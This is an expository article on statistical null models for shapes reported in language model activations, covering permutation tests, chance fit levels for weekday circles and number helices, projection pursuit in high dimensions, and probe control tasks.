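# Null models and statistical controls for circles, helices and other shapes in neural network activations

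## What a reported circle or helix claims, and what a null model is

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each of its layers it computes a long list of numbers for every token. This list, called the token's activation, has 768 numbers in the small version of GPT-2 and 4,096 in Mistral 7B. Researchers can treat each activation as a point in a space with one dimension per number and study how the points for related words are arranged. They report that these points often form simple shapes, with weekdays and months on circles in calendar order and whole numbers on a helix, a curve that coils as it advances.

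A null model helps check such a report by generating data, or whole networks, that lack the claimed structure but keep other stated properties of the original. Running the same analysis on the original and the generated version shows how the reported circle compares with what the analysis returns when there is no circle. This comparison matters because a circle could appear by chance when there are only seven days of the week to place in thousands of dimensions and the analyst chooses which layer and view to plot.

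The best-known warning about this is a brain-imaging study, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). The team put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what the people were feeling. Of 8,064 small volumes in the image, 16 passed a threshold for activity that pure noise should pass once in a thousand tests. None passed after the team corrected for the number of tests. Bennett and colleagues later found that about a quarter of the 2008 brain-scan studies in the journal *NeuroImage* had skipped that correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation from a network known to contain no relevant mechanism.

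The running example is the weekday circle that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They gave two openly available models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, 49 prompts ending in phrases such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of the seven weekdays and durations of one to seven days. They recorded the activation on the day's token from the residual stream, the vector to which each layer adds its output. In two-dimensional plots, the days formed a ring at many layers.

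Other studies average activations first. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) put each weekday into 20 sentences, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and took the mean of the 20 activations. The mean over prompts that share a label is that label's centroid, so seven points represent the week. Averaging removes what the other words contributed, but it also hides the spread of single tokens. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) notes that centroids can line up neatly even when individual tokens do not. In ordinary web text, Gupta and colleagues found that the scatter within each weekday was 0.65 times the ring's radius, while the distance between neighbouring days was 0.90 times the radius. Most of that scatter came from shifts that moved all seven days together.

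### How researchers find a shape

The simplest method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The analyst plots the points along two of these directions. PCA uses no labels, so it cannot have forced the days into calendar order. But the analyst still chooses the plane, and the ring does not always appear in the first two components. When Gupta and colleagues used prompts that also contained a clock time, the first component captured the time and the weekdays formed a ring in the next two.

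A supervised fit starts from the labels instead. Number the days α = 0, 1, …, 6 and give each one its place on an ideal circle:

circle(α) = [cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)]

Engels and colleagues trained a probe, a simple model that predicts a label from activations, to map each activation to its day's point on a circle. They used only the five leading principal components, to limit overfitting. If x is the activation and W projects it onto those components, the probe is the 2 × 5 matrix P that minimises the sum of ‖P W x − circle(α)‖² over all prompts, where circle(α) is the point for day α. The circle has seven points for days and twelve for months. The targets form a perfect circle whatever the activations look like, and a flexible enough probe would reproduce that circle from noise, so a circular plot of the probe's outputs is weak evidence. Low error on prompts left out of the fit is much stronger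 evidence.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran the fit in the opposite direction, from the label to the activation. They took addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99 in three mid-sized models and described the activation on the token for a number a as

h(a) = C B(a)ᵀ

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)], with T = 2, 5, 10, 100

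The term a gives a straight line. Each cosine and sine pair gives a circle that the numbers go round once every T steps, and the matrix C places the line and the circles in activation space. With one period, this is an ordinary helix. With four periods, several circles share one line, which the two authors call a generalised helix. To fit it, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components, found C by linear regression and mapped the result back to the full space. B(a) has nine entries, but only eight can be nonzero when a is a whole number, since sin(2πa/2) is then always zero.

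Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods partly from the data and partly by judgement. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods, to the activations of the model GPT-J for the numbers 0 to 360, and found clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They were wary of the long periods in the same spectrum, but added 100 because that wave was large and because people count in base 10.

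In this notation, other shapes are different lists of functions. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) writes a line as a single linear term, a circle as one cosine and sine pair, and a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) as two pairs with different periods. Adding functions to a list can never worsen its fit to the same data, so a good fit for a helix is not by itself evidence for a helix over other shapes.

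Researchers can also search without choosing the words in advance. Engels and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. SAE training penalises active directions, so the SAE is likely to learn many directions, each suited to one stretch of a circle, rather than two that span the circle's plane but have to be active together. Neighbouring directions point nearly the same way, so the researchers grouped directions by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and ran PCA on the result. Among 1,000 such groups in GPT-2, they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the 20th century. The circles usually appeared on the second and third components, because the first tracked a general intensity.

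In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) also found that SAE directions divide up curved shapes in this way, but concluded that similarity between directions may not be enough to find the shapes. In this literature, a manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which the values of a concept lie, though Bhalla and colleagues describe the word as "partly convention" and "partly hope".

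### Five claims that one plot can suggest

Someone who sees the seven days of the week arranged in a ring may draw any of the conclusions below. Each needs its own null model because each has a different alternative explanation.

1. The order is not chance. The points follow the calendar more closely than points with arbitrary labels would. The null shuffles the labels, or draws the points at random, and repeats the analysis.

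2. Training produced the shape. A network with random weights still passes along a good deal of what is in its input, and probes can pick that up. The null is the same architecture without the training.

3. The model adds something to what the text statistics give. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the circle of months in simple word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word and learn only from which words occur near each other. They proved that a circle follows if the rate at which two months appear together, relative to how common each is, depends only on the interval between them. A large model's circle could be a true product of training and still contain nothing beyond these counts. The null is an embedding built from the counts alone.

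4. Points between the observed values mean something. A smooth curve through seven centroids passes through places where no weekday sits. Engels and colleagues saw "very early on Monday" shift towards Sunday and took this as a sign of continuous time. Gupta and colleagues got shifts of similar size from phrases such as "very rainy", and their other tests also favoured seven separate states over a continuous ring. One null here is a set of phrases that have nothing to do with time. A broader one is a model with seven states and nothing in between.

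5. The model uses the shape. GPT-2 has a weekday circle, yet it solved 8 of the 49 weekday problems, and giving the same day every time would score 7. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on the other hand, Engels and colleagues changed the answers by moving activations around the circle. The null is an equally large change in random directions.

Even a successful intervention can leave the fifth claim ambiguous. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" The model has a circle of months, but it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and only then converts 14 to February. This probably does not contradict Engels and colleagues, who intervened on the token where the prompt names the day. Feucht and colleagues found circles on that token too, but on the last token, where the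 addition happens, they could not reliably find one until several layers after the answer had begun to form. So the circle may well carry the named month to later layers without being used to do the addition.

A later claim can also hold when an earlier one fails. For example, a circle that comes entirely from word counts fails the third claim but can still satisfy the fifth. Seven separate states can be in perfect calendar order with nothing meaningful between them.

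### Test statistics, p-values and effect sizes

To compare a real shape with its null, one needs a single number that measures how well the shape fits, computed alike on both. This is the test statistic, T. For the weekday probe it might be the share of variation in the circle's coordinates that the probe predicts on unseen prompts. For the helix it might be the share of variation in the activations that the formula accounts for. The analyst computes T on the real data, generates B null data sets or networks, puts each one through the whole analysis, and counts how many do at least as well:

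p = (1 + number of null fits at least as good as the real one) / (B + 1)

The p-value is the probability of a fit at least as good as the observed one if the null model were true. Suppose a weekday circle scores 0.90, and 3 out of 100 runs with shuffled labels score 0.90 or more. Counting the original result along with the shuffled runs gives p = 4/101, or about 0.04.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that the added 1s make the test exact when no two runs tie. If the null is true, the real data set is one more draw from it, and its score is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks. The chance that at most b null runs beat it is then (b + 1)/(B + 1). Without the 1s, the formula can return exactly zero, and it gives too many false alarms. With 20 null runs and a threshold of 0.05, the false alarm rate is 2/21, or 9.5%, instead of 5%. In Phipson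 and Smyth's example of a study with 30,000 genes and 1,000 shuffles for each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero without the 1s, even if no gene had any effect.

The number of null runs also limits how small p can be. The smallest p the formula can give, when the real fit beats every null run, is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for B = 20 and 0.0099 for B = 100. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how language models change during training, used 20 shuffles per comparison and notes that p ≤ 0.05 therefore means the real score beat all 20. Twenty shuffles are enough for one planned test, but too few for testing all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and correcting for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 32, which lowers it to about 0.0016, and even a perfect circle needs at least 639 null runs to reach that.

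Because the p-value has a floor, a circle that narrowly beats all 100 null runs gets the same p-value as one that beats them by a wide margin. The effect size distinguishes the two cases. It is the gap between the real score and the average null score, sometimes divided by the standard deviation of the null scores. The undivided gap should always be reported, because dividing by a very small standard deviation can make a trivial gap look enormous. An effect size also depends on the baseline used. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the language model BERT, but they did not significantly beat probes on randomly initialised copies at any layer.

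The conclusion that a small p-value supports therefore depends on what the null model kept. Shuffling the labels leaves the activations unchanged and breaks only their link to the days. Beating shuffled labels is evidence about order, but it doesn't show whether training, word counts or the network's own arithmetic produced the ring. Each null run must also repeat every selection step used on the real data. If the published ring is the best one from 32 layers and four planes, each null run should contribute its own best ring from 32 layers and four planes. This also corrects for multiple tests, because it compares the best real ring with the best null rings.

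## How easily random points look like a circle

If a model gave each weekday its own random direction, regardless of calendar order, the seven centroids would be random points in thousands of dimensions, and any ring among them would arise by chance. The frequency of such rings is the baseline for the first claim, that the days follow the calendar more closely than expected by chance. This frequency depends heavily on how the analyst looks for a ring.

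### Why a perfect fit to seven points is empty

If two random points in d dimensions have every coordinate drawn independently from the same normal distribution, their squared distance is a sum of d independent terms. When d is large, this sum varies little relative to its size. The distance typically differs from its average by a fraction 1/√(2d), which is about 1.1% in the 4,096 dimensions of Mistral 7B and 2.6% in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2. Seven random points are therefore all nearly the same distance apart. *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data* (2008) describes theorems that extend this result beyond the normal distribution. Under mild assumptions, all the pairwise distances are approximately equal when dimensions far outnumber points.

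Seven equidistant points form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional relative of the equilateral triangle and the tetrahedron. They span six dimensions, and if they represent the days of the week, Monday is as far from Thursday as from Tuesday. Noise can produce this arrangement, but so could a trained network that tells the days apart and ignores their order. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) cites neural collapse, in which the class averages in the last layer of a trained classifier end up forming a regular simplex.

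Now train a linear probe to send the seven points to the corners of a heptagon. Subtract the mean from the points and stack them as the rows of a matrix X, with seven rows and thousands of columns. Let Y hold the seven target positions, two numbers each. The probe needs a matrix M such that

X M = Y

X has rank six, so combinations of its columns can produce any list of seven numbers that sums to zero. Both columns of Y sum to zero, so an exact solution exists. The same points can therefore be fitted exactly to any order of the seven days around a ring, including Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Friday. The training R², the share of the variation in the targets that the fit reproduces, is 1.0 for every order.

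The points need not be random or equidistant for this to happen. Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, considered n points in at least n − 1 dimensions, with no redundancies such as duplicates. They proved that for any flat arrangement of n points, some orthogonal projection of the data reproduces it up to an affine map, meaning a shift plus a linear stretch or shear. They demonstrated this with 400 photographs of 10,304 pixels each, and with 62 tissue samples, each with measurements for 2,000 genes. For the tissue samples, they drew a picture in which normal and tumour tissue formed separate groups, then calculated a projection of the data that reproduced it.

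Pires and Branco also proved that whitening such data always yields a regular simplex. Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. Whitening seven weekday centroids would erase a real ring along with everything else about their arrangement.

Leaving one day out exposes the empty fit. Train the probe on Monday to Saturday, then ask it to place Sunday. Many matrices fit the six training points exactly, so take the one with the smallest sum of squared entries, the minimum-norm solution. It responds only to directions in which the six training points differ from one another. *A Statistical Characterization of Regular Simplices* supplies the geometric fact needed here: when one point leaves a set of equidistant points, the others are all equally far from it and all equally far from their own average. The line from that average to Sunday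 is therefore at right angles to every direction the probe responds to, and the probe puts Sunday exactly where it puts the average of the other six. The corners of a heptagon centred on zero add up to zero, so

predicted Sunday = (sum of the other six corners) / 6 = −(1/6) × true Sunday

The prediction is a sixth of the radius from the circle's centre, on the side opposite the held-out point. Its squared error is (7/6)², or about 1.36, times the squared radius. Guessing the centre would give a squared error of one squared radius, so the held-out R² relative to that guess is −0.36.

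A real ring improves the prediction gradually. Suppose the ring's two dimensions each carry r times as much variance as each of the other four. The same minimum-norm probe then places the missing day at

1 − 7/(2 + 4r)

times its true position. At r = 1, the case of equidistant points, this is −1/6. At r = 3 the ring holds 60% of the variance, and the missing day lands in the right direction at half the radius. As r grows, the prediction approaches the true position.

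To test for a circle of days on held-out data, the analyst has to leave out every sentence about one day. If Sunday appears in 20 sentences and only two are left out, the probe learns Sunday's position from the other 18 and places the missing two correctly, even when the seven days have random directions. Good predictions on unseen prompts therefore show that the probe has learned something stable about each day, which may have nothing to do with their order.

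Reducing the dimensions before fitting a circle can still leave a high R² by chance. Engels and colleagues gave their circular probe five principal components. Seven weekday centroids span only six dimensions, so the average R² by chance with five components is 5/6. With 49 independent points it would be only 5/48. But their 49 prompts are not independent, since the seven that name Monday would all share Monday's random direction, so the true baseline could be much closer to 5/6. They mainly used the probe to change the model's answers, which is a separate test.

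### What views pure noise can offer

With more points, the analyst has less freedom. Statisticians have studied this problem as projection pursuit, the search for low-dimensional views of data that look interesting. *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1984) shows that most projections of high-dimensional data look approximately like a Gaussian bell curve under suitable conditions, roughly that most points lie at similar distances from the origin and most pairs of points are nearly at right angles. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (Dümbgen and Zerial, 2011) treats projections to a plane or any other fixed number of dimensions, where most views look like a blend of round Gaussian clouds with different widths and a common centre. Such a blend is densest in the middle, where a ring has a hole, so a plane chosen at random is unlikely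 to show a ring even if the data contain one in some other plane.

Analysts, however, don't choose planes at random. They show the most striking view they found, so the relevant theorem concerns the most unusual views. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, analysed pure Gaussian noise, with the number of points n and the number of dimensions p both growing. The result depends on the ratio p/n:

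- If p/n grows without limit, the noise has projections that approximate any distribution at all.
- If p/n settles at a finite value above zero, some non-Gaussian shapes are still possible and others are not.
- If p/n shrinks to zero, every projection looks Gaussian.

Some of these results extend from lines to planes and higher dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the ratio of dimensions to points is 585 for seven centroids and 41 for 100 numbers, so studies of circles and helices are usually close to the first case. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday, which lowers the ratio to 0.08. Noise in the individual excerpts is then much less likely to look like a shape, but the excerpts still name only seven different days, however much text is collected.

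Noise may also contain a structured-looking projection that algorithms can't find. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, studied noise in which the numbers of points and dimensions grow in fixed proportion. They determined exactly which one-dimensional distributions a broad class of algorithms, including many gradient-based ones, can find in it. They suggest treating a projection whose distribution falls outside that set as a sign of real structure. The theorem covers projections onto a line, so it gives no threshold for a ring in a plane.

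A more practical defence is to restrict the choice of view. Bickel and colleagues found that if each projection may use only a few of the original variables, all views of the noise look Gaussian again. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) similarly imposes a structure on the data before searching. PCA also restricts the choice, since its components don't depend on whether the result looks round. An analyst who plots pairs of leading components chooses from a few dozen planes, rather than every plane in the space, and can count them.

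### How much variation a circle explains by chance

The reverse fit, which predicts the activations from the labels, is harder to achieve because a few functions of the label cannot fully reproduce thousands of activation coordinates. Its chance level is still above zero.

Let k be the number of independent label functions, leaving out the constant term. A circle has two, a cosine and a sine. Let X again hold the n centred points as rows, and let H be the n × n matrix that projects onto the k functions after centring. The share of the variation in the activations that the fit reproduces is

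R² = trace(H X Xᵀ) / trace(X Xᵀ)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For equidistant points, X Xᵀ is the same constant times the identity on every list of n numbers that sums to zero. There are n − 1 independent lists of this kind and the functions cover k of them, so

R² = k / (n − 1)

The chance R² is 2/6, or 0.33, for a weekday circle and 2/11, or 0.18, for a circle of months. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to the numbers 0 to 99 has eight functions, excluding the sine that is always zero, so its chance R² is 8/99, or about 0.08. Their reduction to 100 principal components does not change that value if each number contributes one activation, because 100 points span at most 99 dimensions.

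The weekday figure has a geometric meaning. *Symmetry without a manifold* shows that a circular code that uses all its frequencies equally is a regular simplex. Seven equidistant points therefore contain three circles, in planes at right angles to one another, and each circle holds a third of the variance. Each step in the calendar moves one place round the first circle, two places round the second and three places round the third. Even a set of days in no order therefore contains a perfect weekday circle, so a claim of calendar structure needs the first circle to hold much more than a third of the variance.

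If the n points are not equidistant, R² still averages exactly k/(n − 1) over all possible label assignments, as long as the points are not all identical. Equidistant points give the same R² for every assignment, but points that vary mostly in one direction can give a much higher or lower R² by chance. In the extreme case where seven centroids lie on a single line at random, normally distributed positions, a weekday circle explains more than 70% of the variation in 9% of draws. Exceeding the average of one third is therefore too weak a test on its own.

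A simple rescaling at least puts different shapes on a common footing:

adjusted R² = (R² − k/(n − 1)) / (1 − k/(n − 1))

The corrected R² is zero at the chance average and one for a perfect fit. A raw R² of 0.50 becomes 0.25 for the weekday circle and 0.46 for the helix. The correction is valid only if the analyst chose the functions before looking at the data. Kantamneni and Tegmark picked some of their periods after looking at the spectrum of the activations, and the helix's chance average of 8/99 does not account for that choice.

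### How often the days fall into order

Many readers judge a plot by the order of the labels, not by R². To calculate how often the right order appears by chance, go round the centre of the plot and read off the days by angle, starting from Monday. The other six can follow in 6! = 720 orders. If the labels have no connection to the geometry, all 720 are equally likely. Two of them count as correct, since the calendar can run clockwise or anticlockwise. For n labels the probability is

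2 / (n − 1)!

If points fall around a ring in random order, the chance that the order is correct, ignoring starting point and direction, is 1 in 360 for the seven days of the week and 1 in 19,958,400 for the twelve months. For the four seasons it is 1 in 3, so a ring of seasons in the correct order is almost no evidence.

An analyst can also test the order without choosing a plane. This test uses distances in the full space to find the shortest closed tour through the seven centroids, then checks whether the tour visits the days in calendar order. For random points, the probability that it does is again 1/360.

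These odds assume that the order must be exactly right, but people looking at a plot may be more forgiving. Seven of the other orders differ from the calendar by one swap of neighbouring days. If an analyst would also have called those "roughly in order", the chance rate rises to 8/360, or 1 in 45. The test also doesn't measure spacing, so seven days squashed into a thin ellipse, or bunched on one side of the centre, can pass.

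### Correcting for the search

The 1/360 chance applies to one plot, but an analyst may search through many. For example, if PCA is run on the individual activations at each layer of a 32-layer model and ten components are kept, each layer has 45 pairs of components, which gives 32 × 45 = 1,440 planes. On average, 1,440/360 = 4 of them will show the weekdays in perfect calendar order by chance, or 32 if the analyst also accepts orders with one swap of neighboring days. PCA on the seven centroids alone yields only six components and 15 planes per layer, which still gives an average of 1.3 perfect orders across the 32 layers.

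According to *Projection Pursuit*, an introduction to the method of that name, scanning the 45 scatterplots of a ten-dimensional data set "already tests the limits of most observers' patience". A script can search many more, and a reader who sees one published ring can't tell how many plots were searched to find it.

There are still four accidental rings on average even though the planes are related, but the rings tend to occur in clusters. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations, and an accidental ring at layer 10 will often still be there at layer 11. One model might therefore have no accidental rings and another a dozen. Because neighbouring layers are similar, a ring that persists through ten consecutive layers is also weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations.

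For the twelve months, the same 1,440 looks produce an average of 1/13,860 correct orders, so even a careless search is very unlikely to find the months in sequence by accident. Having five more labels reduces the risk of a chance match more than any reasonable limit on the number of plots would.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a BERT model with random weights to illustrate the problem. It correlated every principal component at every layer with sentence sentiment, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the correlations were significant at the 0.05 level before correcting for the number of tests. The paper treats this as the easy case because a standard correction removes these false positives.

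For shapes, the most direct correction is to repeat the whole search on null data and compare the best real ring with the best ring from each null run. If the null data are made by shuffling the day names, each run should use the same shuffle in every layer, to preserve the similarity between neighbouring layers. For example, if the best real ring scores 0.95 and the best null ring scores at least that high in 120 of 999 runs, the p-value is (120 + 1)/(999 + 1), or about 0.12.

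The comparison with null searches is useful only if the score is graded. If the score records only whether the days are in order, many null searches will also reach the maximum, and a real weekday ring could not score higher. A graded score, such as the share of the total variance that lies on the circle, can still distinguish a large ring from an accidental one in two minor components.

Pires and Branco recommend the same approach for high-dimensional data in general. They applied five outlier-detection methods to the 62 tissue samples. One, ROBPCA, flagged 10 of the 40 tumour samples, although its settings should flag about 1 in 40 when the data are normally distributed. Pires and Branco then simulated 500 data sets with the same group sizes, means and covariances but no outliers. ROBPCA flagged a median of 12 samples in these, so the 10 it flagged in the real data were no more than it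 typically flags when there are no outliers. In simulations with 5 genes instead of 2,000, the median fell to 2.

Another remedy is to choose the plane using one part of the data and test it on the rest. Gupta and colleagues did this with their web text, fitting the weekday subspace to 16,879 excerpts and analysing the other 32,799. This prevents the plane from fitting accidents in individual sentences, but it cannot correct for a chance arrangement of the seven days. If Monday has a random direction in the model, it has the same direction in both parts of the text, so a ring that arose by chance in the first part will reappear in the second.

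To guard against that, the analyst has to choose and test on different labels. With 100 numbers, the analyst can choose the layer and the periods on a random 50 and test the helix on the other 50. Seven weekdays are too few to split this way, but the analyst can choose the layer and the pair of components using months, then make a single plot of the weekdays. Random points would again have a 1/360 chance of appearing in the right order.

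### The search that turned up the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues reported enough about their search that we can apply these counts to it. In GPT-2, they divided the roughly 25,000 directions that a sparse autoencoder learned at layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected about 500 by eye, using the first four principal components of each. In Mistral 7B, they used a different clustering method to group 65,536 directions at layer 8 into about 2,700 clusters, and inspected about 2,000. They found the weekday and month circles in both models. In Mistral 7B, they found no other cluster that was obviously interesting and clearly multi-dimensional.

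Four components form six planes, so the GPT-2 inspection covered up to 3,000 views. Only the views of clusters that respond to weekday names count for the weekday claim, because no others can show the weekdays in order. If there was one such cluster, random placement would give an average of 6/360, or 1/60, correct orders across its six planes. For months, the figure is about 1 in 3.3 million. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the month circle and a weak one for the weekday circle, which also reappeared when the team searched a second model.

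It is much harder to calculate the odds that the broader finding, that some clusters contain meaningful shapes, arose by chance, because nobody can count all the patterns that the people looking at the plots would have accepted. They would presumably also have noticed an alphabet in order, a grid, or a spiral of years. A null search could instead measure how often they choose clusters by chance, by mixing clusters with reassigned token labels into the set and asking the same people to pick out the interesting ones.

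Engels and colleagues also ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters with two automatic scores, averaged over the planes formed by neighbouring components. The separability index is the smallest statistical dependence between the two coordinates of the cloud of points as it is rotated through 1,000 angles. A low value suggests two independent features sharing a plane. The mixture index is the largest share of the points that any narrow band contains. A high value suggests that the cloud is often close to a single line or point and does not need two dimensions. A ring has a high separability index because its coordinates depend on each other at every angle, and a low mixture index because no narrow band contains most of its points.

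Multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index ranked the weekday, month and year clusters 9th, 28th and 15th. Ranking each cluster by its worse position on the two scores put them 8th, 105th and 12th. The team had already picked these clusters by eye because they looked like rings, and the scores favor rings. So the chance of all three landing in the top 28 can't be taken as about 1 in 50,000, a figure that assumes the clusters were named in advance. The high ranks show that the scores match the team's visual judgment of the clusters' shape. They aren't evidence of calendar order, since neither score uses the labels. The team was also unsure whether it had failed to interpret some of the other high-scoring clusters.

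The plots for the weekday arithmetic prompts came from a much narrower search. Engels and colleagues plotted the top two components at every layer of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. That gives 32 plots per model, of which an average of 0.09 would show the weekdays in the correct order by chance. The rings appeared at many layers, though not all. Because neighbouring layers are so similar, rings at many layers are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The month plots, made in the same way, are far stronger evidence that the order is not accidental.

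## Shuffled labels, control tasks and surrogate data

The odds of 1 in 360 apply to a yes-or-no outcome, whether seven days fall in calendar order. The chance distribution of a graded score, such as the R² of a circle fit, has no equally simple formula because it depends on the positions of the actual points. A permutation test estimates this distribution by keeping the real activations and shuffling only their labels.

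### The permutation test

For a weekday circle, the test runs as follows:

1. Record the activations, which stay the same for the rest of the test.
2. Fit the circle with the real labels, leaving out one day at a time, and score the fit on the days left out.
3. Shuffle the seven day names, so that every Monday sentence might now count as a Thursday sentence.
4. Refit with the same settings and score the new fit in the same way. If the real analysis chose among layers or planes, make that choice again.
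5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, count the shuffled fits that score at least as well as the real one, and calculate p from the count, with the added 1s.

The score has to be computed on the held-out days, because every ordering of the week fits the training days perfectly, so real and shuffled labels would score the same on them.

Take the earlier example of a ring that holds 60% of the variance. The probe places each missing day at half its true radius, so the held-out R² is 0.75. For the average over all possible orders, let r again be the variance in each ring dimension divided by the variance in each of the others. Then

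average shuffled R² = 1 − (49/6) × (4 + 2/r²) / (4 + 2/r)²

This ring has r = 3, so the shuffled average is −0.58, and the real labels score 1.33 higher. No other order scores as well as the calendar, so p is as small as it can be. It is equally small at r = 1.1, where there is hardly a ring. There, the real labels give an R² of −0.20, which is worse than guessing the centre of the circle every time, and the shuffled average is −0.36. Real activations are noisier than this idealised example, but a small p-value from a shuffle test should still be reported with the held-out R².

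Rotating or reversing the week leaves the circle fit unchanged, so only 360 orders of the days are distinct, and an analyst can test them all. The smallest possible p is then 1/360, or about 0.0028. More random shuffles cannot lower it, since about one in 360 will reproduce the calendar order. The simplest correction for testing 32 layers requires p below 0.0016, which no weekday ring can reach, even a perfect one. Repeating the search across all layers on each shuffle avoids the problem, because it produces a single p-value. Months have nearly 20 million distinct orders, so this limit hardly matters for them.

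### Which labels can change places

A permutation test is valid if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that under the null model the data would be equally probable with the labels swapped. Suppose the null model is that a network gives each weekday a random direction. All the sentences about one day can then swap labels with all the sentences about another, but individual sentences can't. Twenty sentences about Monday share a word, so their activations are similar even if the network doesn't represent the order of the days.

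Shuffling labels sentence by sentence can therefore produce a false circle. Suppose the seven days have random directions, and the analyst has 20 sentences for each day and tests the probe on held-out sentences. With the real labels, R² is close to 1 because the probe has learned where each day lies. If the analyst shuffles all 140 labels individually, each day's sentences get a mixture of the seven names and R² drops to about zero, so the real labels always score higher. If the analyst instead shuffles the names among the days, so that all of a day's sentences still share one name, R² stays close to 1 and the real order has no advantage. The sentence-level shuffle only tests whether the activations distinguish the days, so testing their order requires the day-level shuffle.

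Whole values can also fail to be exchangeable. If a model only separated the weekend from the working week, the calendar order would still score above average because it puts Saturday next to Sunday. A third of all orders do the same, so this could not produce a small p-value by itself. The problem is more serious with numbers. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found a sharp jump at 100 in the first principal component of the numbers 0 to 360. That jump would make the real order score better than a shuffled one even without a helix.

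The remedy is to shuffle within groups. To test for a circle with period 10, for example, the analyst can swap 34 with 38 but not with 78. Each shuffled data set then keeps the difference between the thirties and the seventies and changes only the order within each block of ten. If the real order still fits the circle better than the shuffled orders do, the fit is related to the last digit.

### Control tasks and selectivity

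Researchers who study grammar in language models had a similar problem before anyone reported a weekday circle. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs might find the part of speech in the activations. It might also just identify each word and memorise the usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn to match the frequencies of 45 real parts of speech. A word kept its tag in every sentence, so a probe could learn the tags only by identifying words and memorising the assignment. They defined

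selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The main experiments used the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Its 0.1-point gain in accuracy may therefore have come from its greater capacity. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

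Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on the second layer than on the first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which helps the probe without showing that the layer represents grammar better.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives each word one fixed tag, even though a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. A probe does best on the control task by memorising these tags and guessing the most frequent one for unfamiliar words, so the control may be a poor match for the real task. The paper recommends control functions, which alter the representation instead of the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits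 it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs more effort to reach the same accuracy gets a worse score, and the paper reports that this measure does not need the tuning that selectivity does.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks. It trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate probe. This method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper argues that a representation can still contain what the control task requires when the labels are random. Word identity is enough to solve the task, and activations usually contain it, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. This seems right, and Hewitt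 and Liang rely on the same fact to explain the difference between ELMo's layers.

Selectivity remains a standard idea, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property". Whether this inference holds depends on what the control labels preserve. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by using two controls. The study trained probes on activations from a model's written-out reasoning to predict which activations would work when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position.

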